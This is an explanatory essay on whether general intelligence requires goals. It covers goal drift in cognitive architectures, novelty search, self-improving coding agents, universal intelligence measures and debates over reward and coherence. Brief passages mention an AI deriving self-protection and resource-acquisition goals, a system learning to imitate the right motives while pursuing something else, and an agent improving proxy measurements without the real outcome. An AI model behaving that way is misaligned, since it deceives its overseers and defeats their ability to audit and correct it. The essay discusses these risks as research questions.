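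| What have running systems shown? | GPS worked as a difference-engine, and Minsky's laboratory built a block-stacking robot. Nobody has demonstrated the whole design | It can derive new goals and settle conflicts in small tasks | The attention economy works as a memory. CogPrime was only partly built, and the 2026 design is incomplete |

None of these systems has come close to broad human competence. Mikeda and Goertzel observe that most current conversational agents have no explicit motivational mechanism and rely on whatever their language models pick up from prompts and training. Yet those agents can do far more than NARS or OpenCog. The case for the middle position therefore rests mainly on its fit with human psychology and on arguments about limited resources, which would apply to any mind.

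### Can anyone trust a mind whose goals drift?

A builder who gives a machine a fixed goal can use that goal to help predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could rewrite itself many times and that we could still know its goals would stay the same. In all three designs, by contrast, knowing the system's initial goals may not help us much to predict its later ones.

Minsky asks what stops one part of a mind from taking control of the rest, and his answer is evolution. He supposes that this happened to many individuals in the past, who left few descendants because they were not versatile enough. The survivors inherited many ways to think and ways to avoid common mistakes. He admits that a destructive goal can still spread through a person's mind "like a mental malignancy". This is a reasonable account of why most people are fairly stable. But a newly built machine has no such history,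 so its engineers would have to design the higher-level Critics that detect when something has gone wrong.

Wang denies that the stability Yudkowsky wants can be achieved. A system that can't foresee all the results of its actions may do harm while pursuing a harmless goal, so keeping the goal fixed doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. He recommends giving the system's experience as much attention as its original goals, because the goals it derives depend on what it has come to believe. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), he also replies to Omohundro. He agrees that a general AI will very likely derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. But people have such goals too, he points out, and the danger comes from pursuing them regardless of the consequences, so the task is to keep them from becoming dominant.

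The design of NARS gives good reason to doubt that a goal must take over once it forms. But only other goals with enough evidence behind them can hold back a dangerous one, and those goals can drift too. A good upbringing makes trouble less likely, but it doesn't let the robot's owner predict what the robot will want in ten years.

Goertzel has changed his position the most on this question. In 2012 he claimed that an AI with an ethical goal system and rigorous reasoning should behave ethically more often and more reliably than any human being. In his essay on open-ended motivation, he says it will generally be impossible or infeasible to foresee what goals such a mind will seem to pursue after it has transformed itself. The earlier claim seems hard to rely on if such a transformation is possible.

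His later work looks for limits on the change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes goals about the system's own goals, which would either keep them stable or moderate how they evolve. MetaMo adds a mathematical condition. If *x* and *y* are two possible states of the system's motivation, *F* is one cycle of updating and *D* measures the distance between states, then

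*D*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *D*(*x*, *y*) + ε, with *c* less than 1.

For example, if *c* is ½ and ε is 0.1, two states 8 units apart will be at most 4.1 apart after one cycle. Repeated cycles bring that limit down towards 0.2, so a small disturbance can't grow into a large difference in behaviour.

That would be a useful guarantee against sudden swings, but it doesn't determine where the system ends up. Two copies of a robot could converge on the same bad motive. Mikeda and Goertzel also blend each new motivational state with the old one, so the state changes only a little at a time, but these changes add up. A system that moves 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards a new state in each cycle will have covered 63 per cent of the original distance after 100 cycles.

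They have not yet proved that their scoring rule meets MetaMo's condition. They also warn that a system might learn to imitate the right motives while pursuing something else, and they want engineers to be able to audit its needs, its actions and its reasons for those actions. An engineer auditing the household robot could then see that "the house is quiet" was still among its strongest goals and investigate why.

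## Searching without a fixed objective

Minsky, Wang and Goertzel let a mind's goals change, but goals still direct much of what it does. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley of the University of Central Florida make the more radical criticism that aiming at a distant goal can prevent a system from reaching it. One of their examples is a finger trap, a woven tube with a finger pushed into each end. Pulling the fingers apart, the obvious way to free them, tightens the tube. You first have to push them together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction.

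GPS had similar trouble with the river puzzle, where someone has to row the boat back. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive, because improving the measure of progress can lead away from the solution. They propose open-ended search, which keeps producing new and different results without a fixed objective.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Their method, novelty search, is a kind of artificial evolution. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies some of them with random changes, and discards others. Normally it scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal and breeds from the best. Novelty search changes only the score:

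1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were new when they appeared.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from the most similar behaviours, and add it to the archive if the score is high enough.
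4. Breed from the candidates with the highest scores.

If μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* behaviours nearest to *x*, the novelty of *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ).

Suppose *k* is 3. One robot stops in a crowded dead end, where its nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away, so it scores 2. Another stops in an empty corridor, where its nearest neighbours are 20, 30 and 40 units away, so it scores 30. The program breeds from the second robot even if it is further from the exit. Once many of its descendants have stopped in that corridor, stopping there scores low, and the search spreads elsewhere. The program checks whether any robot has reached the exit only to decide when to end the search.

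### The dead end

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network. The goal-based version rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. In the hard maze, some dead ends lead towards the goal. A robot that drives into one scores well, and a small change to its network that takes it out again usually lowers its score. The route to the goal first passes through places with much lower scores, so the population collects in the dead ends.

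The table gives the number of runs in which a robot reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. Even in the medium maze, goal-based search needed about three times as many trials as novelty search.

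The fault lies in the measure of progress. If the program had measured distance along the corridors, the true route would have brought steady improvement. But somebody has to know the route to measure that distance, and Lehman and Stanley argue that nobody knows the route to a really ambitious goal. A planner with a map could also solve the maze, because it can back out of a dead end. So the experiment is evidence against judging every step by how close it seems to the goal, and much weaker evidence against having a goal.

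In a second test, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. Goal-based search can favour a robot that falls a long way forwards, which may be a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling until the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for goal-based search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from goal-based search walked 6.8.

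### Why greatness cannot be planned

Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to human achievement in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They question the assumption that the best way to accomplish anything worthwhile is to set it as an objective and pursue it with conviction (quoted in FoAM's reading notes on the book).

Some of the evidence for searching without a fixed objective comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations. Over many generations, they produced recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars. Stanley bred a car from a picture that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley asked whether setting such a picture as the objective from the start would have a hidden drawback.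 When a program rewarded resemblance to a finished picture such as the skull, the results were usually poor even after 30,000 generations. Woolley (2012) blames the assumption that the intermediate stages will look more and more like the goal.

Stanley and Lehman argue that ambitious achievements depend on earlier results, which they call stepping stones, and that these often look nothing like what they lead to. Vacuum tubes, for example, made early electronic computers possible, but the tubes' inventors weren't trying to build a computer. They conclude that someone who keeps only what resembles the final goal will throw away the stepping stones, and would do better to collect whatever seems interesting. Their argument is about distant goals, and they accept that it makes sense to aim directly at a modest goal when the steps to it are known.

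The examples are persuasive, but the people in them had goals too. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes wanted to detect and amplify radio signals. A chain of inventions can lack an overall goal even though each inventor has one. People also sometimes reach a distant goal on purpose, as with the 1969 moon landing, though rockets had already put a man in orbit when President Kennedy set that goal. Collecting interesting things also doesn't guarantee finding any particular one, such as the skull image that Picbreeder's visitors found.

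### What people still have to choose

Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze. A robot could then keep scoring as novel by driving into the empty space outside, without learning anything about corridors. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also warns that the method gets lost in unrestricted domains. A household robot that evolved its behaviours this way could keep finding new ways to break cups. Critics' objection that goal stacks fail in open worlds therefore applies to novelty search too.

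Novelty search can still work well when the description of behaviour is long. In the walled maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during each trial, which gave 400 numbers, and novelty search worked about as well as before, although the walls still limited what a robot could easily do. *BR-NS* (2021) describes searches in large behaviour spaces that go round in circles because the archive is too small to cover where they have been. Novelty search also succeeds less often in harder mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports 48 successes in the hard maze, 39 in a harder one and 24 in the hardest.

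*Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) points out that in the standard method, people also have to design the description of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley described a robot by where it stopped because the task was to get somewhere. When they described it only by its distance from the goal, the number of successful runs in the hard maze fell from 39 to 11 out of 40. Robots on opposite sides of the goal could count as identical, so the search could miss a useful new position. The experimenters had used the goal to decide which differences between robots mattered, even though the search did not use it to score them.

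Novelty can also be worthless. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) describes the "noisy TV" problem, in which a system mistakes noise for something new. Static on a television screen never repeats exactly, so a system that seeks only novelty could watch it forever.

### Many niches, each with its own goal

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better than goal-based search. They suggest using the two together, because novelty search doesn't reward refining a solution once it has been found. Jean-Baptiste Mouret had already combined them in the maze in 2009. Searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but also rewarding closeness to the goal produced more exact ones.

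Quality-diversity methods look for many different solutions and try to make each one good. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, people divide the possible behaviours into cells, and the program keeps the best candidate it has found for each cell. If θ is a candidate, *b*(θ) its behaviour and *Q*(θ) its quality, then for every cell *N* the program looks for

max *Q*(θ), with *b*(θ) in *N*.

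Suppose the candidates are programs for making tea, grouped into cells by speed and noise and judged by the taste of the tea. A slow, quiet program competes only with other slow, quiet ones. If its cell was empty, it stays there even though its tea is bad, and a later variation of it may make good tea quickly.

Antoine Cully and colleagues used this method in 2015 to give a six-legged robot a collection of about 13,000 ways to walk. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried a few of these and usually found, within two minutes, one that worked. It could recover because the search had kept gaits that were not the fastest for an undamaged robot. The search still favored faster gaits, but only within each cell.

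Momennejad and Raileanu object that such systems can replay a stored skill but don't break it into parts and recombine them. A person who can pour tea and carry a tray can work out how to serve soup, but a collection of complete behaviours gives a robot no general way to do this.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues use an archive to improve a program that writes software. The name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

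The system starts with one coding agent, a language model plus Python code that gives the model tools and a way of working. The model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the records of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

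After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, another set of tasks. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them, though the scores are noisy and some of the difference may be due to chance.

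The full system also did better than a version with no archive, which always modified its newest working agent. But that version didn't use the scores to choose which agent to build on, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. A fairer test of pursuing a goal directly would compare the archive with a search that always builds on the best agent so far.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents also rewrite the procedure they use to propose improvements. The researchers tested the system on predicting which papers conferences had accepted and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores from five runs, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

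| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The archive clearly helped, but comparing it with scores of zero overstates how much. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it answered in the wrong format, and the version without an archive sometimes scored well above zero, as its interval shows. That version also replaced each agent with its successor regardless of their scores, so comparing against it has the same weakness.

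Both systems combine open-ended search with fixed tests that people chose. The 2025 paper concedes that these tests tie self-improvement to a single objective, unlike a truly open-ended process. *Hyperagents* says its results don't yet show that improvement can continue without limit.

Newer systems try to make better use of stepping stones. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, so an agent that scores poorly itself can still count as promising. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that Group-Evolving Agents combine material from different branches of the search. This partly provides the recombination that Momennejad and Raileanu want.

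### Intelligence before there are goals

In all these systems, people decide what counts as an agent and how to score it. Intelligence is usually defined as how well an agent achieves goals, which assumes an agent, an environment separate from it, and a goal. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think theories of intelligence should start earlier than this, because something has to identify a problem before anyone can solve it. They argue that a "universal goal" covering every possible goal wouldn't help, because having a goal means favouring some outcomes over others, and whatever served one part of the universal goal would harm another.

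The theory of open-ended intelligence, which Goertzel draws on, treats intelligence as the process by which agents and their goals form. A baby, for example, babbles before it has anything definite to say. By interacting with other people, it comes to distinguish objects, to want particular ones and to ask for them. A theory that starts with a child asking for milk doesn't explain how the child came to have that goal. Ohlsson found the same gap in the theory of problem solving.

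It is much less clear what observation could count against the theory of open-ended intelligence. Weinbaum and Veitas say that the concept "can never be spoken of clearly". No experiment can refute a definition, though it can be too broad to be useful. Hurricanes and snowflakes also form without a plan and acquire a boundary. The theory's proponents have to explain why these aren't intelligent or accept that they are, at least slightly.

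Weinbaum and Veitas also claim that we are unlikely to understand a truly general AI without such an approach. Suppose engineers built a machine with goals fixed in advance, could explain how it worked, and found that it handled as many unforeseen tasks as people do. That would seem to refute the claim, but a supporter could reply that the engineers and their society were part of the process that formed the machine's goals. If that reply is always available, no evidence can count against the theory.

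Researchers could learn more by giving two learning systems the same computing power and experience, letting only one form its own goals, and testing both on tasks nobody had foreseen. If the system that formed its own goals repeatedly did no better, there would be little reason to think that forming its own goals makes a machine more general.

### Agents that set their own goals

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, also want to explain learning that never settles on one final task, but they keep agents and goals in the theory. They complain that researchers use "open-ended learning" for a mixture of properties, such as autonomy and curiosity, and they define open-endedness by the one property they consider essential. A process is open-ended if, from time to time, it produces observations, rewards or goals that an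 observer considers new, and never stops doing so. The paper concentrates on agents that learn a growing collection of skills for reaching different goals.

This definition is also hard to test, because nobody can observe a process forever. An agent that has produced nothing new for a year might produce something new tomorrow. But researchers can easily measure a limited version, such as how many new goals an agent learns to reach each month. The result still depends on the observer. Lehman and Stanley note that novelty search could keep producing robots that stop in slightly different parts of a maze long after people had lost interest.

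In 2004 Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez described an agent that creates a new skill when it notices a striking event, such as a light coming on, and then practises making the event happen again. Researchers call agents that generate or choose their own goals autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Like a child hopping to the door, such an agent can practise something nobody needs it to do.

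The agent also needs a way to decide what to practise. One method is to favour the goals where it is improving fastest. Suppose a household robot's success rate rises over a week from 98 to 99 per cent at lifting cups and from 40 to 55 per cent at pouring water, but stays at zero for juggling. The robot will practise pouring until it stops improving, then move on. This method also avoids the noisy television problem, because a robot makes no lasting progress at predicting random static.

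But the builder still wrote the rule that makes the robot seek progress, just as Lehman and Stanley wrote the formula for novelty. Such systems use a fixed rule to choose what to do next, even though they have no fixed final goal. If that rule is bad, the robot can keep setting itself useless goals.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that a system can keep becoming more general only through open-ended exploration. In their view, an agent that remembers its solutions and keeps looking for challenges at the edge of its abilities should eventually overtake one that learns from a fixed set of data. They give the example of a virtual assistant trained on fixed data, which would fall out of date as the world changed.

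That seems right in the long run, but it leaves open how general a system can become before it needs to explore. Language models have since become the most general AI programs anyone has built, mainly through training to predict text and then to earn reward on chosen tasks. People did much of the exploring for them, first by writing the text and then by finding new data and tasks where the models did poorly.

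## Goals as a measure of general intelligence

To call language models the most general AI programs ever built, we need a way to compare how general two systems are. The best-known proposal uses goals, and it leads to the strongest defence of the view that goals are part of general intelligence. If general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, then a general mind without goals is a contradiction.

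In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) based this definition on what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common. They accept that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing any goal, but its intelligence would then be unobservable and make no practical difference.

### Adding up reward over every environment

An agent has to find out what its goal is. Legg and Hutter don't want to assume that every machine understands language, so they use reward, as animal trainers do with dogs. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what earns reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

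An agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, is

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*.

- The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these.
- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in one environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A long random string has no description much shorter than itself.
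- 2⁻ᴷ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose only two environments exist, a simple one with *K* = 2 and a more complex one with *K* = 5. Their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125.

| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All-rounder | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.231 |

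The specialist gets the higher overall score, even though it is useless in one of the two environments. The simple environment has eight times the weight of the other, so the all-rounder loses more by doing slightly worse there than it gains by doing perfectly in the other.

Most specialists score badly because the formula covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low, because chess has only a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation should beat it, since almost every environment has some regularity that such a program can use. But narrowness lowers an agent's score much less if its speciality is simple.

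The formula may also undervalue people. Much of the human brain is devoted to processing information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter admit that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If that were true, many people would conclude that the formula measures something other than general intelligence.

### Who chooses the weights

Legg and Hutter can't give infinitely many environments equal weight, so they favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but we would think it odd to bet on that. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that bet on the simpler pattern.

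*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An environment's simplicity is also different from its ease or importance. For example, an environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does may be very complex, yet any agent succeeds in it.

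A more technical problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Chess is very simple in a language with a built-in command for it. If a change of language swapped the complexities in the example, the specialist would score 0.031 and the all-rounder 0.275. By a theorem, changing the language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That number is small compared with a long enough description, but the weights are powers of two, so a difference of only 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million.

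Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage this can do. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible environments before it has seen any evidence. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses the same kind of weights as the intelligence measure, and it gets the highest possible score if the two sets match. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior for any fixed way of behaving that a computer could carry out, for example sitting still:

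1. They describe an environment that looks normal as long as the agent sits still. If it ever moves, it gets no reward again.
2. They give this environment ten times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together. (The factor can be larger.)
3. An agent with these weights expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from moving, because it gives the threat a probability of 10/11.
4. If sitting still brings an expected reward of 0.2, the agent sits still, even if moving would actually bring 0.9.
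5. The threatening environment and the ordinary ones look identical while the agent sits still, so it never sees any evidence against the threat.

AIXI with a suitably bad prior scores almost as low as any agent can on the ordinary measure. If the measure uses the dogmatic weights instead, an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" unless someone can identify a natural choice of language for describing environments. They call their bad examples unnatural but report that a serious attempt to define such a language failed.

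Adding exploration helps the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. This would eventually lead the agent to leave its chair. However, Leike and Hutter warn that thorough exploration means trying actions the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't remove the measure's need for weights.

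No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity (*K*) of every environment, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tested agents on a random sample of short programs. Legg and Veness had to choose a programming language for those programs. Any benchmark involves a similar choice, including ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar games.

### Goals that matter to somebody

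Goertzel's answer is to choose the weights openly. His measure of pragmatic general intelligence gives each environment a weight *ν* according to how likely the system is to face it, and each goal *g* a weight *γ* according to how much it matters there. Leaving out a term for the time allowed, an agent's score is

Σ *ν*(*μ*) × *γ*(*g*, *μ*) × *V*(*μ*, *g*),

where *V* measures how well the agent achieves goal *g* in environment *μ*. If the two environments in the example are equally likely and have one goal each, the specialist scores 0.5 and the all-rounder 0.9. Goertzel also has a version that divides by the computing resources used. If the all-rounder needs three times as much computing as the specialist, its score falls to 0.3 and the specialist wins again.

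This measure is more useful to someone choosing a household robot, because it can leave out environments that no household contains. But it measures generality only relative to a list of environments, so Deep Blue would get a very high score on a list that contained only chess. Goertzel therefore measures separately how widely a system's competence is spread. The specialist's breadth is zero, because all its competence is in one environment, while the all-rounder's is close to the maximum for two environments.

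Liron Shapira proposes a threshold he calls goal-completeness. A system is goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and act effectively to achieve it. He compares this to the history of video games. Early arcade games had circuits built for one game, but manufacturers later switched to general-purpose processors that could run any game as software. Shapira expects AI to develop similarly, with a general engine that accepts any goal.

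"Any goal" can't be meant literally, because a goal could specify the position of every atom in a room, which no person or machine could arrange. But a system that reads its goal and can act on it does better than random behaviour when we average over all goals, although some critics argue that no system can. Suppose a robot controls three lamps, which can be on or off in eight patterns. If a goal can be any set of acceptable patterns, there are 256 goals. A robot that ignores its goal reaches half of them, whatever it does. A robot that reads its goal and can work the switches reaches all but the one that accepts no pattern. Reading the goal stops helping only if the robot doesn't know what the switches do and can't learn.

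Goal-completeness makes sense if it means reaching a wide range of goals that people can state and that somebody could achieve. But we then have to decide how wide the range must be and how much success is enough, the same decisions Goertzel builds into his weights. Engineers also may not converge on one general engine. Many simple devices still use a small, limited chip because it is cheaper and easier to check.

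### Is one reward enough?

These measures all test an agent on many goals. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the bolder claim that a single goal could produce general intelligence. They hypothesise that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel needs to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. They argue that even a trivial reward would be enough in a rich enough environment. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a company that collects pebbles.

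Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Researchers had previously treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned them together, and the same method worked for chess. However, each game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the environments animals face.

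TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its only support is that known solutions are consistent with it. This seems a little harsh, since Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward could produce any behaviour, but make the stronger claim that many different rewards would each lead to the same broad abilities. Still, it is hard to see what would refute this stronger claim. If an agent failed to become intelligent, a supporter could say that its environment was too simple or its learning method too weak. Course slides from McGill University, where one of the paper's authors teaches, present the paper as a thought experiment.

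Rich environments also don't always require intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if we judged animals by their number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Bacteria live in the same complex world as squirrels and succeed by this measure without a general mind. Likewise, an agent rewarded only for keeping its battery charged might find a socket and stay there.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept the use of reward but object to making it a single number. Suppose a robot can clean the kitchen in three ways, each scored for speed and quietness.

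| Method | Speed | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Silent | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, no choice of weights makes the balanced method best, because it always gets 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more. Yet a family with a sleeping baby and guests on the way might well prefer the balanced method. This is a stronger objection to weighted averages than to single-number rewards in general, because the balanced method would be best if the reward were the lower of the two scores.

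Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument about changing goals. A robot that records speed and quietness separately can change its behaviour almost immediately when the baby wakes up, whereas one that has only ever received a combined score has to relearn which actions are quiet. They also point out that animals have many separate drives. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the body has several signals for salt alone. Evolution may favour whatever leads to more offspring, but the animals it produces don't need to represent that goal.

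In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot repeatedly serves Ann and then Bob, and the host wants them to have the same drink, either tea or coffee. For tea for both to earn more than tea for Ann and coffee for Bob, serving Bob tea must earn more than serving him coffee. But for coffee for both to earn more than coffee for Ann and tea for Bob, the reverse must be true.

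The contradiction disappears if the state includes what Ann received. Silver and colleagues let rewards depend on the whole history, so this result doesn't refute them. But it shows that whoever writes the reward must first describe the situation in enough detail, much as Ernst and Newell had to for GPS.

The wider claim behind this research is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, quoted in lecture slides from McGill University (2022), that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out when this is true. The preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and a further condition on how they treat delay. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan recommend that researchers keep these conditions in mind rather than take the hypothesis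 for granted.

Silver and Sutton suggest in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a user could ask to become fitter, and that a learned function could turn this request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the reward in response to the user's feedback. The reward is still a single number, but what it measures can change, which answers part of Vamplew and colleagues' complaint. It still relies on measurements that stand for fitness, and the agent could improve those without making the user fitter.

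### High scores without stored goals

Even if Legg and Hutter are right that general intelligence is success at many goals, a generally intelligent system need not work by storing goals and dividing them into subgoals. An observer can measure how well a system achieves a goal whether or not the system represents that goal.

One of Legg and Hutter's test environments contains a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but climbing and then sliding down earns more than five times as much as resting for the same two steps. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom. An agent that plans two steps ahead climbs, but an agent that follows the fixed rule "always climb" earns just as much reward.

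In principle, the same is true of the whole measure. Leike and Hutter use a version in which later rewards count for less and less. They prove that a program can get as close as we like to AIXI's score by taking AIXI's early actions from a stored table and then doing anything at all. Legg and Hutter are happy to call such tables intelligent, because their definition puts no limits on how an agent works inside.

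Nobody could build the table, though. With ten possible observations at each step, it would need 10²⁰ entries for the twentieth step alone. A real system has to produce good behaviour with much less memory, and representing goals may be one of the best ways to do that. This argument for goals is more promising than the one from the definition, but it depends on facts about memory and computing time, and other compact methods might work as well.

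Goal-completeness comes closer to requiring a mechanism. A system that accepts a new goal as input and acts on it an hour later must keep some trace of the goal. An engineer could look for that trace and change it, as with the tea robot. But the system might still go straight from the goal to its next action, without subgoals or a stack.

### Every behaviour maximises something

The argument that any sensible agent can be described as maximising a utility function is a weak defence of goals, because the description fits any behaviour. Some defenders of goals use it, and Waser used a version of it against Loosemore. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent's history, it could have had a utility function that ranked that history above all others.

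Such a function is easy to write. Suppose a broken robot spins on the spot until its battery runs out. Let

*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is exactly what the robot did, and 0 otherwise.

The robot has achieved the highest possible utility, but that alone doesn't show that it is intelligent. A stone rolling down a hill also achieves the highest possible utility if we write the utility function to match its path.

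According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function is following a strategy that some other strategy beats. Many people inferred from this that advanced AI would pursue goals. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) disputes that inference. Shah argues that every behaviour fits some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so fitting one isn't enough to make a system goal-directed.

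Omohundro describes a driver who circles forever between three cities. The driver looks irrational if he cares only about where he ends up, but if he likes driving in circles, he is getting exactly what he wants. Calling him incoherent therefore requires an assumption about what he cares about, which the mathematics of the coherence arguments doesn't supply.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning "technically sound" but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior. If the driver does want to be somewhere and would rather not waste money on petrol, he gains by making his preferences consistent. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes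 and can change how it chooses, but it gives the spinning robot no reason to start caring about anything. Shah's argument is also compatible with advanced AI having goals for other reasons, such as people deliberately building systems to pursue them.

### When a goal description tells us something

A description that fits every possible behaviour can't help us predict what a system will do. If the spinning robot gets a new battery, the function that gave 1 to its first performance gives 0 to everything it might do next. A useful goal description must be much simpler than a record of the behaviour and must predict what the system will do in new situations.

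Suppose a robot makes ten trips through a maze of 256 cells, each from a different starting place and each 20 steps long. With four possible directions at each step, recording its movements takes 400 bits, and a utility function made to fit those movements has to contain the whole record. The description "it takes the shortest route to the door" needs only 8 bits to specify the door's cell, plus a short general rule for finding routes. This description also predicts the eleventh trip, and we can test it by blocking a corridor and checking whether the robot takes the shortest remaining route.

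Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour, one that lists its responses to what it senses and one that gives a goal the system is trying to reach. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each, starting from assumptions about which explanations are likely. They tested the method on objects moving around a small grid. The result depends on those starting assumptions, as Legg and Hutter's measure does, but more observations can correct them.

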